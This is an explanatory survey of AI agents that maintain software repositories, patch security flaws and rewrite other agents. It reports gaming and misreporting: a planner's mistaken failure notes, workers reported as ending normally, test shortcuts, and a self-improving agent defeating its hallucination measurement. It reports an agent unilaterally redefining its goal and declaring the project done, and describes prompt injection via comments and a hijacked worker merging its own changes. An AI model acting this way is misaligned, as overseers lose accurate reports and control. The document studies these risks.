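The other note was about Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes updates to the libraries a project uses. The fleet rebases these proposals (reapplies them to the latest main version). GitHub withholds a project's ordinary passwords and keys from tests that Dependabot starts, so tests that needed a database failed on every update. The planner identified this cause and still recognized it after the error message changed. Then Holloran pushed a commit to one of the updates, and the tests failed again. The keys were available this time because Holloran's commit had started the run, but the planner again attributed the failure to missing keys. The actual cause was a fault in the setup of new databases, which was crashing three parts of the application. Another pull request, with no library changes, had failed the same two tests hours earlier.

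A mistaken note is worse than a mistaken guess because every later run reads it. Holloran now requires agents to quote the log line that shows why a failure is harmless. They must also date each note and keep its evidence. Agents may rerun a failed check once. If it fails the same way again, the planner sends a worker to investigate. Agents may not make a flaky test pass by skipping it or adding retries.

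The limit of one rerun doesn't suit every test. One login test fails 30 percent of the time on some branches, so it fails twice in a row 9 percent of the time by chance. For that test, the agents check whether it also fails on the unmodified main version. Another check, with a passing score of 0.85, scored the speed of web pages at either about 0.69 or about 0.90. No change had made the pages slower, but a worker spent a whole run searching the project's history for one.

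Holloran found the Netlify error by reading the log himself. With 36 pull requests waiting, a reviewer could easily have accepted the comment.

### Misled workers and hijacked workers

*The Orchestrator That Runs My Repos Is Now Open Source* (Holloran, 2026) describes the program that runs the fleet, and counts nine repositories instead of eight. Most of the program is a 544-line file of English instructions. Its automatic formatter skips such files because reformatting them would change the prompts the workers receive.

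The script that starts each run contains comments about past failures. Claude Code used to stop background workers after ten minutes, long before they could open a pull request, and then report that the run had ended normally. Holloran raised the limit to 90 minutes, still shorter than the gap between any two runs, and made the script check for the message Claude Code prints when it stops a worker.

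The agents never ask for permission before they act, and they can change the files that control CI. A stranger could therefore try to give them orders in a bug report or a comment. Holloran's safety model has several defenses against this:

- A filter removes comments from anyone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator, and from all bots. Holloran's tests extract the filter commands from the English instructions and run them on sample comments, so CI fails if someone weakens them.
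- If a task began with text from outside, such as a user's feedback, the worker can't upload its own change. The planner uploads it after a script has confirmed that it leaves CI settings, library lists and deployment files alone.
- The machine holds no passwords for the live systems, and each full test gets a temporary database.

Holloran says the controls can stop a worker that outside text has misled, but not one that an attacker has hijacked. All the workers run under the same user account on the Mac mini, so a hijacked worker can read everything that account can read. For months, that included Holloran's own GitHub login, so a hijacked worker could presumably have approved and merged its own pull request as Holloran. It would have broken the rule that only a person merges, and no one would have noticed.

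Library updates are another possible way in for an attacker, because installing a new version can run code written by the library's developers. Filtering comments doesn't prevent this. The ban on changing library lists applies only to tasks that begin with outside text, and it could hardly apply to updates, which have to change those lists.

### Steinberger limits what agents may start

Holloran lets agents attempt almost anything and checks the result before the merge. Peter Steinberger, who maintains many open-source projects, applies more of the control before the agent starts work. In a post from May, Steinberger (2026) describes instructions that have Codex sort issues and pull requests by whether they fit the project's vision, whether the code allows a clear, high-confidence answer, and whether there is a clear fix. The agent reads the vision in a file called VISION.md before judging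 what it can handle alone.

SkillsMP, a directory of instructions for agents, has a copy of Steinberger's file. Before starting, the agent must confirm that it is on the main version, that it can download the latest changes, and that the folder has no unsaved edits. If any check fails, it must stop and ask. It may not set edits aside, discard them or switch to another version without explicit direction. Bun's agents disrupted each other's work with commands like these. Holloran's workers avoid the problem because each has a fresh copy of the repository, while Steinberger's file is for an agent that works in the maintainer's own folders. In another copy of the file, *GitHub Project Triage* on skills.sh, a request to "triage" covers only the current project by default.

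Instructions like these can also run in a loop. OpenAI's *Automations* describes how Codex can return to the same conversation on a schedule, for example to check a pull request and respond to new review comments. An agent that keeps its conversation depends less on notes than Holloran's planner does, though a long conversation eventually fills the context window.

The weak point of Steinberger's method is that it relies on the agent to judge which issues are clear. Experiments by Ji and colleagues suggest that agents often act on ambiguous instructions, and an agent that wrongly considers an issue clear won't ask about it. Holloran would still see the resulting pull request before it was merged.

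Julien Déramond, who helps maintain the web design toolkit Bootstrap, started a similar system for about ten repositories in October. *How I maintain my open source projects with Claude agents* (Déramond, 2026) treats the maintainer's review time as the scarce resource. A planner paces the other agents and gives Déramond one question at a time. This should prevent a backlog of 36 pull requests, but it leaves agents idle when he is slow to answer.

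### TheBotCompany hires and retires its workers

Holloran, Steinberger and Déramond all answer questions as the work goes on. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TheBotCompany*, tested how long agents could continue without any answers. A person writes 20 to 80 words on what to build and how to recognize success, and sets a spending limit. Three permanent managers then repeat a cycle:

1. Athena, the strategy manager, chooses the next milestone and the number of rounds of work it may take.
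2. Ares, the execution manager, assigns workers until it considers the milestone complete or runs out of rounds.
3. Apollo, the verification manager, demands evidence such as test results, and accepts or rejects the milestone.

When Apollo rejects a milestone, Ares gets Apollo's criticism and half as many rounds as before. A milestone that started with eight rounds gets four, then two, then one. If Apollo still rejects it after that, Athena has to plan something else. This keeps the agents from going back and forth over one milestone indefinitely.

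A manager creates a worker by writing a file that describes its role, model and permissions. The worker adds what it learns to the file, which stays in use until a manager changes or retires the role. A manager also decides how much of the earlier discussion a worker may see. Apollo can hide all of it from a tester, much as Sumner did with Bun's reviewers.

The researchers ran four projects, each from an empty repository, and gave no further instructions.

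| Project | Milestones | Hours | Cost | Apollo's verdicts | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of Apple's M2 processor | 12 | 49.1 | $527 | 19 | 5.3% |
| Database | 4 | 2.6 | $33 | 4 | 0% |
| Compiler for LaTeX, a typesetting language | 95 | 62.9 | $700 | 97 | 18.6% |
| Python interpreter | 53 | 27.8 | $261 | 27 | 0% |

The percentages represent 19 rejections, 18 of them in the LaTeX project. Apollo rejected nothing in the two projects with exact tests, probably because Ares's team could run the same tests before reporting that it had finished. Lyu and colleagues conclude that separate verification is most useful when quality is a matter of degree. But they never ran a project without Apollo, so their results don't show how many of the rejected faults would otherwise have survived. Athena might have found some of them at the next planning stage.

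Athena's list of eight layout changes that had made things worse failed at least once to prevent a similar mistake. The LaTeX compiler's pages were supposed to look like those of an established compiler, and one test document stood at 97.88 percent similarity. One entry described a change only to paragraphs, so Athena tried the same change on section headings. Apollo accepted the result because the unit tests, which check small parts of the program, all passed. Athena then noticed that similarity had fallen to 97.51 percent and had the change undone. Three milestones after the first attempt, Athena proposed a variant of the same idea, and this time Apollo rejected it. The entry had covered too few cases, the opposite of the problem with the notes Holloran's planner wrote.

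The same project shows that an unsupervised agent can change its goal. The researchers had asked for a "binary identical PDF", a file that matches the established compiler's output exactly. Athena decided that this was impossible, aimed for visual similarity instead, and eventually declared the project complete at an average similarity of 99.21 percent. The compromise may have been sensible, but it changed the specification, and a person should have had the chance to refuse it. Users can raise objections through the system's issue tracker, which the researchers deliberately left unused here.

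Lyu and colleagues also compared TheBotCompany with a single Claude Code agent on the five hardest problems in ProjDevBench, a benchmark in which agents build whole programs and an automatic judge tests them. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, by now an old model. TheBotCompany averaged 53.2 points out of 80 and the single agent 43.6. The whole difference came from one problem, on which TheBotCompany scored 48 and the single agent scored zero. On the other four, both averaged about 54.5. The researchers credit the difference to coordination, but with one run per problem, a single lucky or unlucky attempt could have produced it. TheBotCompany also wrote 1.65 times as many tokens per submission, and one problem took it nine days.

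### A contract for every feature

HireNimbus runs websites, bookings and payments for small local firms that have no engineers. Its chief executive and two lead engineers describe their system in *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi, 2026). One agent turns each request into a contract, which specifies the rules and possible errors in detail. Another agent writes the code from the contract, and a third writes tests from it without seeing the code. If a test fails, an "arbiter" classifies the failure, because each kind needs a different repair.

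| Kind of failure | What went wrong | Immediate repair | What later runs receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | The code breaks a clear rule | Fix the code | A permanent test for the fault |
| Specification gap | The contract left out something necessary | Complete the contract and retry | A better template for contracts |
| Noise | The test environment failed | Adjust the tests or CI | Fewer false alarms |
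| Ambiguity | The contract allows several readings | Clarify the contract and start again | A new rule for writing contracts |

Distinguishing bugs from ambiguities can save a lot of work. If a contract lets customers cancel "within a day", the coder might allow 24 hours while the tester expects a midnight deadline. Asking the coder to try again won't help until somebody decides which deadline is intended.

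After each feature, another agent reviews the failures and proposes changes to the harness. A person must approve anything added to permanent memory. Recent observations stay in a temporary section that agents can shorten or delete. Holloran's planner had no such check on its notes. But a person who approves notes all day may become as inattentive as one who approves permission requests.

The company has measured little so far. In three to four weeks, the harness produced 17 features and 18 sets of tests, and caught five faults before they were merged. Two known faults in the payment system got through. The software looked for deposits only among card payments, so if a homeowner owed $1,000 and had already paid a $200 deposit in cash, which the firm recorded by hand, it would have charged the full $1,000. It also applied discounts incorrectly. The contract mentioned neither case, so the coder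 didn't handle them and the tester didn't test them.

HireNimbus responded by adding a contract-refinement stage and several reviews of the finished work, but it gives no before-and-after figures. Most of the measures that Sengupta and colleagues list, such as the share of contract violations caught before a merge or how often a reviewer's objection is correct, are still proposals. They don't report whether the same kind of failure became rarer, which would be needed to show that the harness learns. People also had to finish some of the work by hand, including two or three of the six websites.

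### How a 2 percent fault rate adds up

A maintenance system makes a long series of changes, and each one starts from the result of the last. Suppose 2 percent of the merged changes break something that nobody notices, and that the breaks are independent. One change is harmless with probability 0.98, and two in a row with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. For n changes and a fault rate of p:

P(at least one unnoticed break) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

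A reviewer who is right 98 times out of 100 would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, chance of letting at least one break through in 100 changes. For the 33 pull requests that Holloran merged in a few hours, the chance would be 49 percent. The 2 percent error rate is only an illustration, since Holloran's real rate is unknown.

Better checks on each change help less than one might hope. If they caught half of the breaks that now go unnoticed, the chance of at least one unnoticed break in 100 changes would still be 63 percent. The checks would have to catch about 19 out of every 20 to bring that chance down to 10 percent.

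It may be easier to detect breakages after changes are accepted. The LaTeX project measured similarity for the whole compiler, so Athena could see that a change Apollo had accepted had done harm, and could undo it before much other work depended on it. If a team runs such a test after every ten changes, it has only ten changes to search when the result gets worse. This works only if the test covers what broke. In TheBotCompany's four projects, 22 of the 31 recorded failures were regressions, mostly drops in a score that the agents were already tracking.

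Benchmarks that give an agent one bug in a clean copy of a project can't measure any of this, though Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests come closer. If broken code doubled the risk of a fault in maintenance, as it did in those chains, the first unnoticed break would raise the fault rate of later changes from 2 to 4 percent.

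## Agents that find and repair security flaws

Holloran's agents finish a job when he merges their pull request. Repairing a security flaw takes longer because attackers can exploit the flaw on any computer that still runs the old version. Agents have become very good at the early steps, and most of the delay now comes in the later ones.

Suppose a photo program shows captions stored inside picture files. Each file states the length of its caption, and the program trusts that number. A repair could go like this:

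1. Detect the flaw. A fuzzer opens thousands of altered pictures, and one of them crashes the program.
2. Reproduce it. An agent opens the same picture in a clean copy of the program, which also crashes.
3. Locate the cause. The program crashes while drawing the caption, but the mistake is in the code that reads the file, which accepted a length of 5,000 characters from a file that holds 200.
4. Write a patch that compares the stated length with the size of the file.
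5. Show that the fault is gone. The picture now produces an error message, and so do others like it.
6. Check that nothing else broke. Ordinary pictures still open with their captions.
7. Get the patch accepted and installed. A maintainer merges and releases it, and users update.

A bad patch can pass some of these steps. If an agent changed only the drawing code, the picture would no longer crash the program, but the search function might still use the false length. If it removed captions altogether, only step 6 would reveal the damage. The agent can also look for the cause in the wrong place. *PatchIsland* (2026) points out that a recent change may only enable an old feature that was already faulty.

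### DARPA plants 63 flaws

The US defense research agency DARPA tested the first six steps in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final. Seven teams each had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, and the teams couldn't intervene. The scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects and contained 63 planted flaws, most of them newly written so that the models couldn't reproduce answers from their training data.

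Teams earned up to six points for a patch and up to two for an input that proved a flaw existed. They lost points for slow or inaccurate work. The organizers tested each patch against the crashing inputs that all the teams had found, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input would probably fail on another team's.

| | Planted flaws | Real flaws nobody had planted |
|---|---|---|
| Found by at least one team | 54 of 63 | 18 |
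| Patched by at least one team | 43 | 11 |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems patched 68 percent of all 63 planted flaws. They patched 80 percent of the planted flaws they found. Early reports, such as CyberScoop's, give lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws.

Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be any scored success, such as proving a flaw or correctly judging an alert, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws they patched, counting both planted and real ones. That figure is high partly because the competing teams repeated each other's work.

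All 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs. The teams patched none of the six real flaws in C programs, although they did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. Six is a small sample, and the maintainers were already repairing one of those flaws. But planted flaws modelled on old ones may also be easier to repair than real ones.

Team Atlanta won with a system called Atlantis. Several groups of programs searched for flaws by different methods and shared promising inputs. Some were fuzzers, and language models wrote scripts to generate inputs for them. Others used models to pick out suspicious code and test it directly. Eight patching agents then tried different ways of repairing the flaws. Making eight attempts is useful because crashing inputs and tests can weed out most of the bad repairs without a person.

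The runner-up, Trail of Bits, took almost the opposite approach. It broke the work into fixed steps, used models only where traditional tools fell short, and avoided the most expensive models. So a good system doesn't necessarily need as many agents as Atlantis had.

The contest couldn't test whether maintainers would want the patches. In a later experiment with the contest's Java flaws, *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) gave each repair system the source code, a crashing input, the program that feeds inputs to the software, and tests of the software's normal functions. An agent with all of these can check much of its own work, but in many real projects it would have to write some of the tests first.

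### How CodeMender checks its patches

Google DeepMind's agent CodeMender puts its patches through several kinds of checks before a person sees them. The Decoder lists the methods, which in the photo program could work like this:

- Static analysis follows the caption's length through the code without running it, and finds the search function that also trusts it.
- Dynamic analysis watches the program's memory while it opens pictures.
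- Fuzzing produces new variations on the picture that caused the crash.
- An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, looks for a length that passes the new check but is still too long for the file.
- Differential testing opens the same pictures in the old and new versions and compares the results.

CodeMender also has a tool that compares the original and modified code and prompts the agent to correct its patch if necessary. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* adds that language models judge whether existing functions still work. Unlike the fuzzer and the solver, these models have the same weaknesses as other reviewer agents. According to SecurityBrief US, a patch reaches a human reviewer only if the checks indicate that it fixes the underlying problem, works as intended and follows the project's style.

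Differential testing results are harder to interpret for a security patch than for a translation like Bun's, because the patch is supposed to change what the program does. Suppose some old cameras recorded caption lengths one character too long. The original program opened their pictures, but the patched version rejects them. The comparison will find this difference, but somebody has to decide whether rejecting those pictures is acceptable.

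In October 2025, DeepMind announced that open-source projects had accepted 72 of CodeMender's fixes in six months, some in programs of up to 4.5 million lines (quoted in TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*). That figure is more than a year old, and it isn't a success rate because it leaves out any patches that maintainers rejected. Google has since connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz finds and confirms crashes, and CodeMender looks for the cause and writes the patch.

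### Anthropic's ledger

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they can find flaws in important software. The company also scans open-source projects itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard:

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
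| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Of the reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the firms' review. Only 1,862 went through the firms, so most of the flaws the firms had confirmed had not reached maintainers that way. Some of those flaws were already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic also lacks the capacity to report all the others.

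A public ledger lists each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about security flaws, reviewed it in November and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic didn't respond to Poireault's request for comment.

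KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the 217 with the 629 on the dashboard. The dashboard includes every flaw that maintainers have released a fix for, whether or not they answered the report. The ledger's labels probably lag behind. The dashboard's total was 421 when Garrity (2026) reviewed the project in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and it has since risen by 208. Despite that rise, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes a count of only 15 new fixes since September.

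Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity, however, also interprets a jump in duplicates, from 2 to about 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Many of the duplicates had already gone to maintainers, some of whom presumably investigated the same flaw twice.

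Even by Anthropic's count, the backlog of unpatched flaws is large. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent. By November they had patched 12 percent, but the number of reports without a patch had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between September and November, Claude found 57 possible flaws for every one that maintainers patched.

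### Maintainers have to read the reports

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) attributes the backlog to the human work of confirming flaws, reporting them, and designing and installing patches. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Customers of Anthropic's tool Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks before the May update. By then, open-source maintainers had patched a total of only 97 flaws reported by Anthropic. The two sets of flaws may not have been equally difficult, but agents can write patches for both. A company can assign paid staff to the job, whereas Anthropic's open-source reports often go to volunteers who didn't ask for them.

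Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, is one of the people receiving these reports. In May, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and were better than ever, so the team couldn't simply ignore them.

In the fall, curl joined OSS Scanner, a service from Anthropic that sends projects its findings without human review if they ask for them. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes what happened when 45 reports of security flaws arrived at once:

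| The curl team's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

VulnCheck had cited an interim count in which curl decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe security flaws. Claude looks better at finding faults in the final count, where 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. It looks no better at recognizing which faults matter for security, though Stenberg adds that the curl team has recently become stricter about what it counts as a security flaw. Most of the problems were theoretical ones that no user had run into.

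The reports came with test cases and often with patches. A few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote the post, and he was considering leaving the program if the findings remained this trivial.

Seven technology companies, including Anthropic, have given $12.5 million to help maintainers deal with the reports, according to the Atlantic Council. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that Anthropic will also give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. From January 2027, it will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. The company argues that agents can now help write fixes, and that keeping a flaw secret for months protects nobody because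 another model will probably find it soon.

A shorter deadline makes sense if rediscovery is as common as Anthropic believes, but the company gives no figure. Anthropic acknowledges that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It will allow extra time for flaws that are hard to fix, and it exempts unreviewed findings like curl's. A deadline may help when a maintainer has been ignoring a report, but not when the maintainer is already working late and has no more time.

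### What could run without a person

Agents can safely find and reproduce crashes on their own if they work in a sandbox, because running the program on a given file shows whether it crashes. They can also write and test patches alone, since a bad patch does no harm until someone merges it. Many flaws don't cause a crash, though. In the StrongDM example, the contractor could open the database because the software checked only the approval. A fuzzer wouldn't detect this flaw unless someone had first specified who should be refused.

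Accepting a patch is slower because a maintainer has to judge whether the program should behave differently, and is responsible for the code afterwards. In the one completely wrong report to curl, Claude misidentified which of two methods was safe, and its advice would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Without a maintainer's judgment, an agent that tested the change against the same mistaken assumption could well have merged it.

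A project could let agents merge a narrow class of patches without human approval, such as a length check that stops a known crash, passes every test and causes no other change that differential testing can detect. Google and Anthropic are more cautious in their own products. Google Cloud has developers approve CodeMender's patches, and Anthropic promises *Claude Security* customers that "nothing ships without your approval."

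Installing updates is easy to automate, as self-updating web browsers show, but a bad update can stop thousands of computers at once. The number of updates is also growing quickly. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that organizations hurrying to patch flaws found by AI can cause outages. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to such patching, though officials and companies had no evidence that the month's outages were connected.

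Organizations can reduce this risk by trying an update on a few computers first. If an update breaks one computer in 1,000, a trial on ten computers has only a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem, while a trial on 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. But a hospital may not have 3,000 similar computers, and its other machines still have the flaw while the trial runs.

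## Agents that rewrite other agents

An agent that can patch software can also patch another agent, because the harness around a language model is ordinary code. A fault in a coding agent can affect every program it writes afterwards, and some agents write their own successors.

Since 2024, researchers have tried having agents rewrite other agents, and the later experiments let agents edit more of the system. In all of these experiments, the agents change only the harness, not the language model.

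### A meta-agent invents new agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes a meta-agent that designs other agents by writing code. People supply a few basic functions, such as one that queries a language model, so the meta-agent has to write only one function for each new agent. That function determines how the agent gets from a task to an answer.

The meta-agent works from an archive of earlier agents. Suppose one agent in the archive answers a math question once, and another answers it five times and picks the most common answer. The meta-agent might propose an agent that also looks for mistakes in each answer before choosing. It describes the idea in words, writes the code, and reviews the design twice to make sure the idea is new. It tries the agent on sample tasks. If the code crashes, the meta-agent can revise it up to five times. The new agent and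 its score go into the archive, and the cycle starts again.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) finds the same cycle of sampling, evaluating and repeating in several other systems. The cycle's weakness is that it can improve the designs without improving the meta-agent that produces them. If the meta-agent is bad at working out why an agent failed, it won't get better at this with more attempts.

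### The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate designer. The agent that solves programming tasks can also change its own code, because that is a programming task too.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. In practice, nobody can prove that a change such as a new search tool will help a language model, so Zhang and colleagues test each change on a benchmark. They also keep a varied population of agents, as in Darwinian evolution.

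The archive starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing or replacing whole files. Each of the 80 rounds then produces one new agent:

1. Choose a parent. The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favoring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Decide what to change. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature. If it kept damaging long files by rewriting them, for example, it might propose a tool that replaces a single passage.
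3. Write the child. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. Test the child. It attempts 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents attempt another 140.
5. Store the child. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system discards the rest.

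The first step matters more than it may seem. In a simplified version, each agent's chance of becoming a parent could depend on this weight:

weight = score ÷ (1 + number of children)

| Agent | Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 20% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.30 | 60% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.10 | 20% |

Agent A has the highest score, but the system picks it only one time in five because it already has four children. Agent B may contain a good idea that needs one more change before it helps. This happened in the actual experiment, where two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. A system that always built on the highest-scoring agent would have abandoned that line.

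### From 20 to 50 percent

The project used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify the agents, and a run took about two weeks. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of solved tasks rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. These scores are low by the standards of late 2026, but they matched or beat those of the hand-designed open-source agents that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison.

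The agents learned to view part of a file and to replace a single passage. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. The researchers had deliberately made the first agent simple so that improvement would be easy to see. Part of the gain probably came from rediscovering useful features that human engineers already knew.

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system that each lacked one part. When the original agent made all the modifications, as in Hu, Lu and Clune's method, scores rose early and then leveled off. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, one bad modification made all the later ones harder.

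The improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5 percent, so a better model was of little use in the original agent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23 to 33 percent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run brought a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20 to 24.5 percent.

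Such a system needs tests that played no part in the selection. The best Polyglot agent solved 19 of the 50 tasks used during the run (38 percent), but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. An agent that can solve 30 percent of such tasks has about a one-in-seven chance of solving 19 or more out of 50, so a system that tries 80 agents and keeps the top scorer will tend to keep one that scored well partly by luck.

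### Hyperagents can change how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine works because its agents practice coding, the same skill they need to change themselves. An agent that judged research papers could become very good at that without getting better at editing its own code. People also wrote the fixed procedure that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents use to decide what to change. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) had similarly criticized self-improving agents in general for relying mostly on fixed loops designed by people.

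*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the changes into one program. The second agent can edit any part of this program, including itself, so the design doesn't need another agent to improve the procedure for making changes. Something would then have to improve that agent too.

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
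|---|---|---|
| Code that solves the tasks | Can change | Can change |
| Procedure for deciding what to change | Fixed | Can change |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed |

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, no better than the older system. The researchers expected hyperagents to have an advantage outside programming, and tested them on two other kinds of task. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted or rejected a paper. In the other, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements so the robot can learn from the scores. The agents practiced by writing formulas for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write one that would get the robot to raise its body as high as possible.

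| System | Paper decisions | Robot's height |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Same, but the agent making changes can't improve | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Same, but without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution made by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

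The scores are medians of five runs on tasks the agents had not seen. The increase from 0 to 0.71 on papers is less impressive than it looks, because the original agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format, and tossing a coin would have scored about 0.5. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine could be due to chance. Their main advantage is that nobody had to adapt them to each kind of task. In the robot test, they nearly always found that the robot should jump, while the adapted system often settled for having it stand up straight.

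Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned something general about making improvements. They took hyperagents from the paper and robot experiments and had them build agents that grade answers to olympiad math problems. For this test, the part that makes changes could no longer change itself. After 50 rounds, the best new agents had a median score of 0.63, while those built by the original, untrained program scored zero. Transferring only the part that makes changes gave almost the same result (0.62), but transferring only the part that solves tasks gave 0.10.

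The trained programs had learned to keep records. One had written a tool to compare scores across generations and a memory to store its conclusions. It noted that version 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, while version 64 was slightly less accurate but more balanced, so it should try to combine them. It later recorded that version 66 had accepted 94 percent of the papers because the previous change had overcorrected. Holloran's planner kept similar notes but had no score to check them against.

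This may have been only a head start. In longer runs of 200 rounds, in which every part could change again, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

Other successors changed different parts of the method. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well whole lineages of agents perform, which should help it find agents whose value appears only in their descendants. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a task, instead of between rounds of testing.

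### A new team for every task

Some meta-agents design a team of agents for a single task instead of trying to produce one good agent. The system in *Meta-Agent*, for example, divides up the work, looks up outside information the workers will need, writes their instructions and tools, and checks the results.

The paper's example is a small function that returns "true" if any two numbers in a list differ by less than a given threshold. The meta-agent creates four agents. The first works out the rules and unusual cases, such as an empty list. The second chooses a method, the third writes the code and the fourth checks it. Each has a contract that specifies its inputs and outputs.

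When a check fails, the system has to decide where the mistake came from. In this example, it could happen in three ways:

| Kind of error | What might happen | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The plan covers the empty list, but the coder forgets it | The coder tries again with the checker's comments |
| Upstream | The first agent writes "no further apart than" instead of "closer than", and the coder follows it | The first agent corrects the rule, and then the coder tries again |
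| Structural | No contract requires anyone to pass on the function's name, so the coder invents one | The meta-agent redesigns that part of the team |

Like HireNimbus's "arbiter", the system saves work by matching the repair to the cause, and most mistakes need only a small repair.

Before the team starts, the system also checks that each agent's code is well formed. A model then works through some typical inputs to predict whether the agent would behave as its contract requires, which is weaker evidence than running the agent. The contracts and the checks also come from the same reading of the task, so if the meta-agent misunderstood it, the whole team could share the misunderstanding.

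The paper reports that its teams consistently did better than other multi-agent systems on coding and reasoning tasks. But in *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, models rarely built an agent that beat one designed by people. A badly designed team does limited damage because the next task gets a new team, whereas a bad change in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive can pass to every later generation.

### An agent defeats its own measurement

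In a preliminary safety experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. One agent raised its score by defeating the measurement without solving the problem. StrongDM's agents had taken shortcuts with ordinary tests, but each shortcut affected only one program. Here the shortcut became part of an agent that could produce new agents, which could inherit it.

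A self-improving system is especially prone to this because it tries many changes and builds on those that score well. Even if only one change in 100 raises the score without improving the work, the chance of at least one appearing in 80 rounds is 55 percent.

This can happen without the agent intending it. Once the change appears, the agent's high score makes it a likely parent. More rounds and stronger selection should produce better agents, but they also make it more likely that a false improvement will take over.

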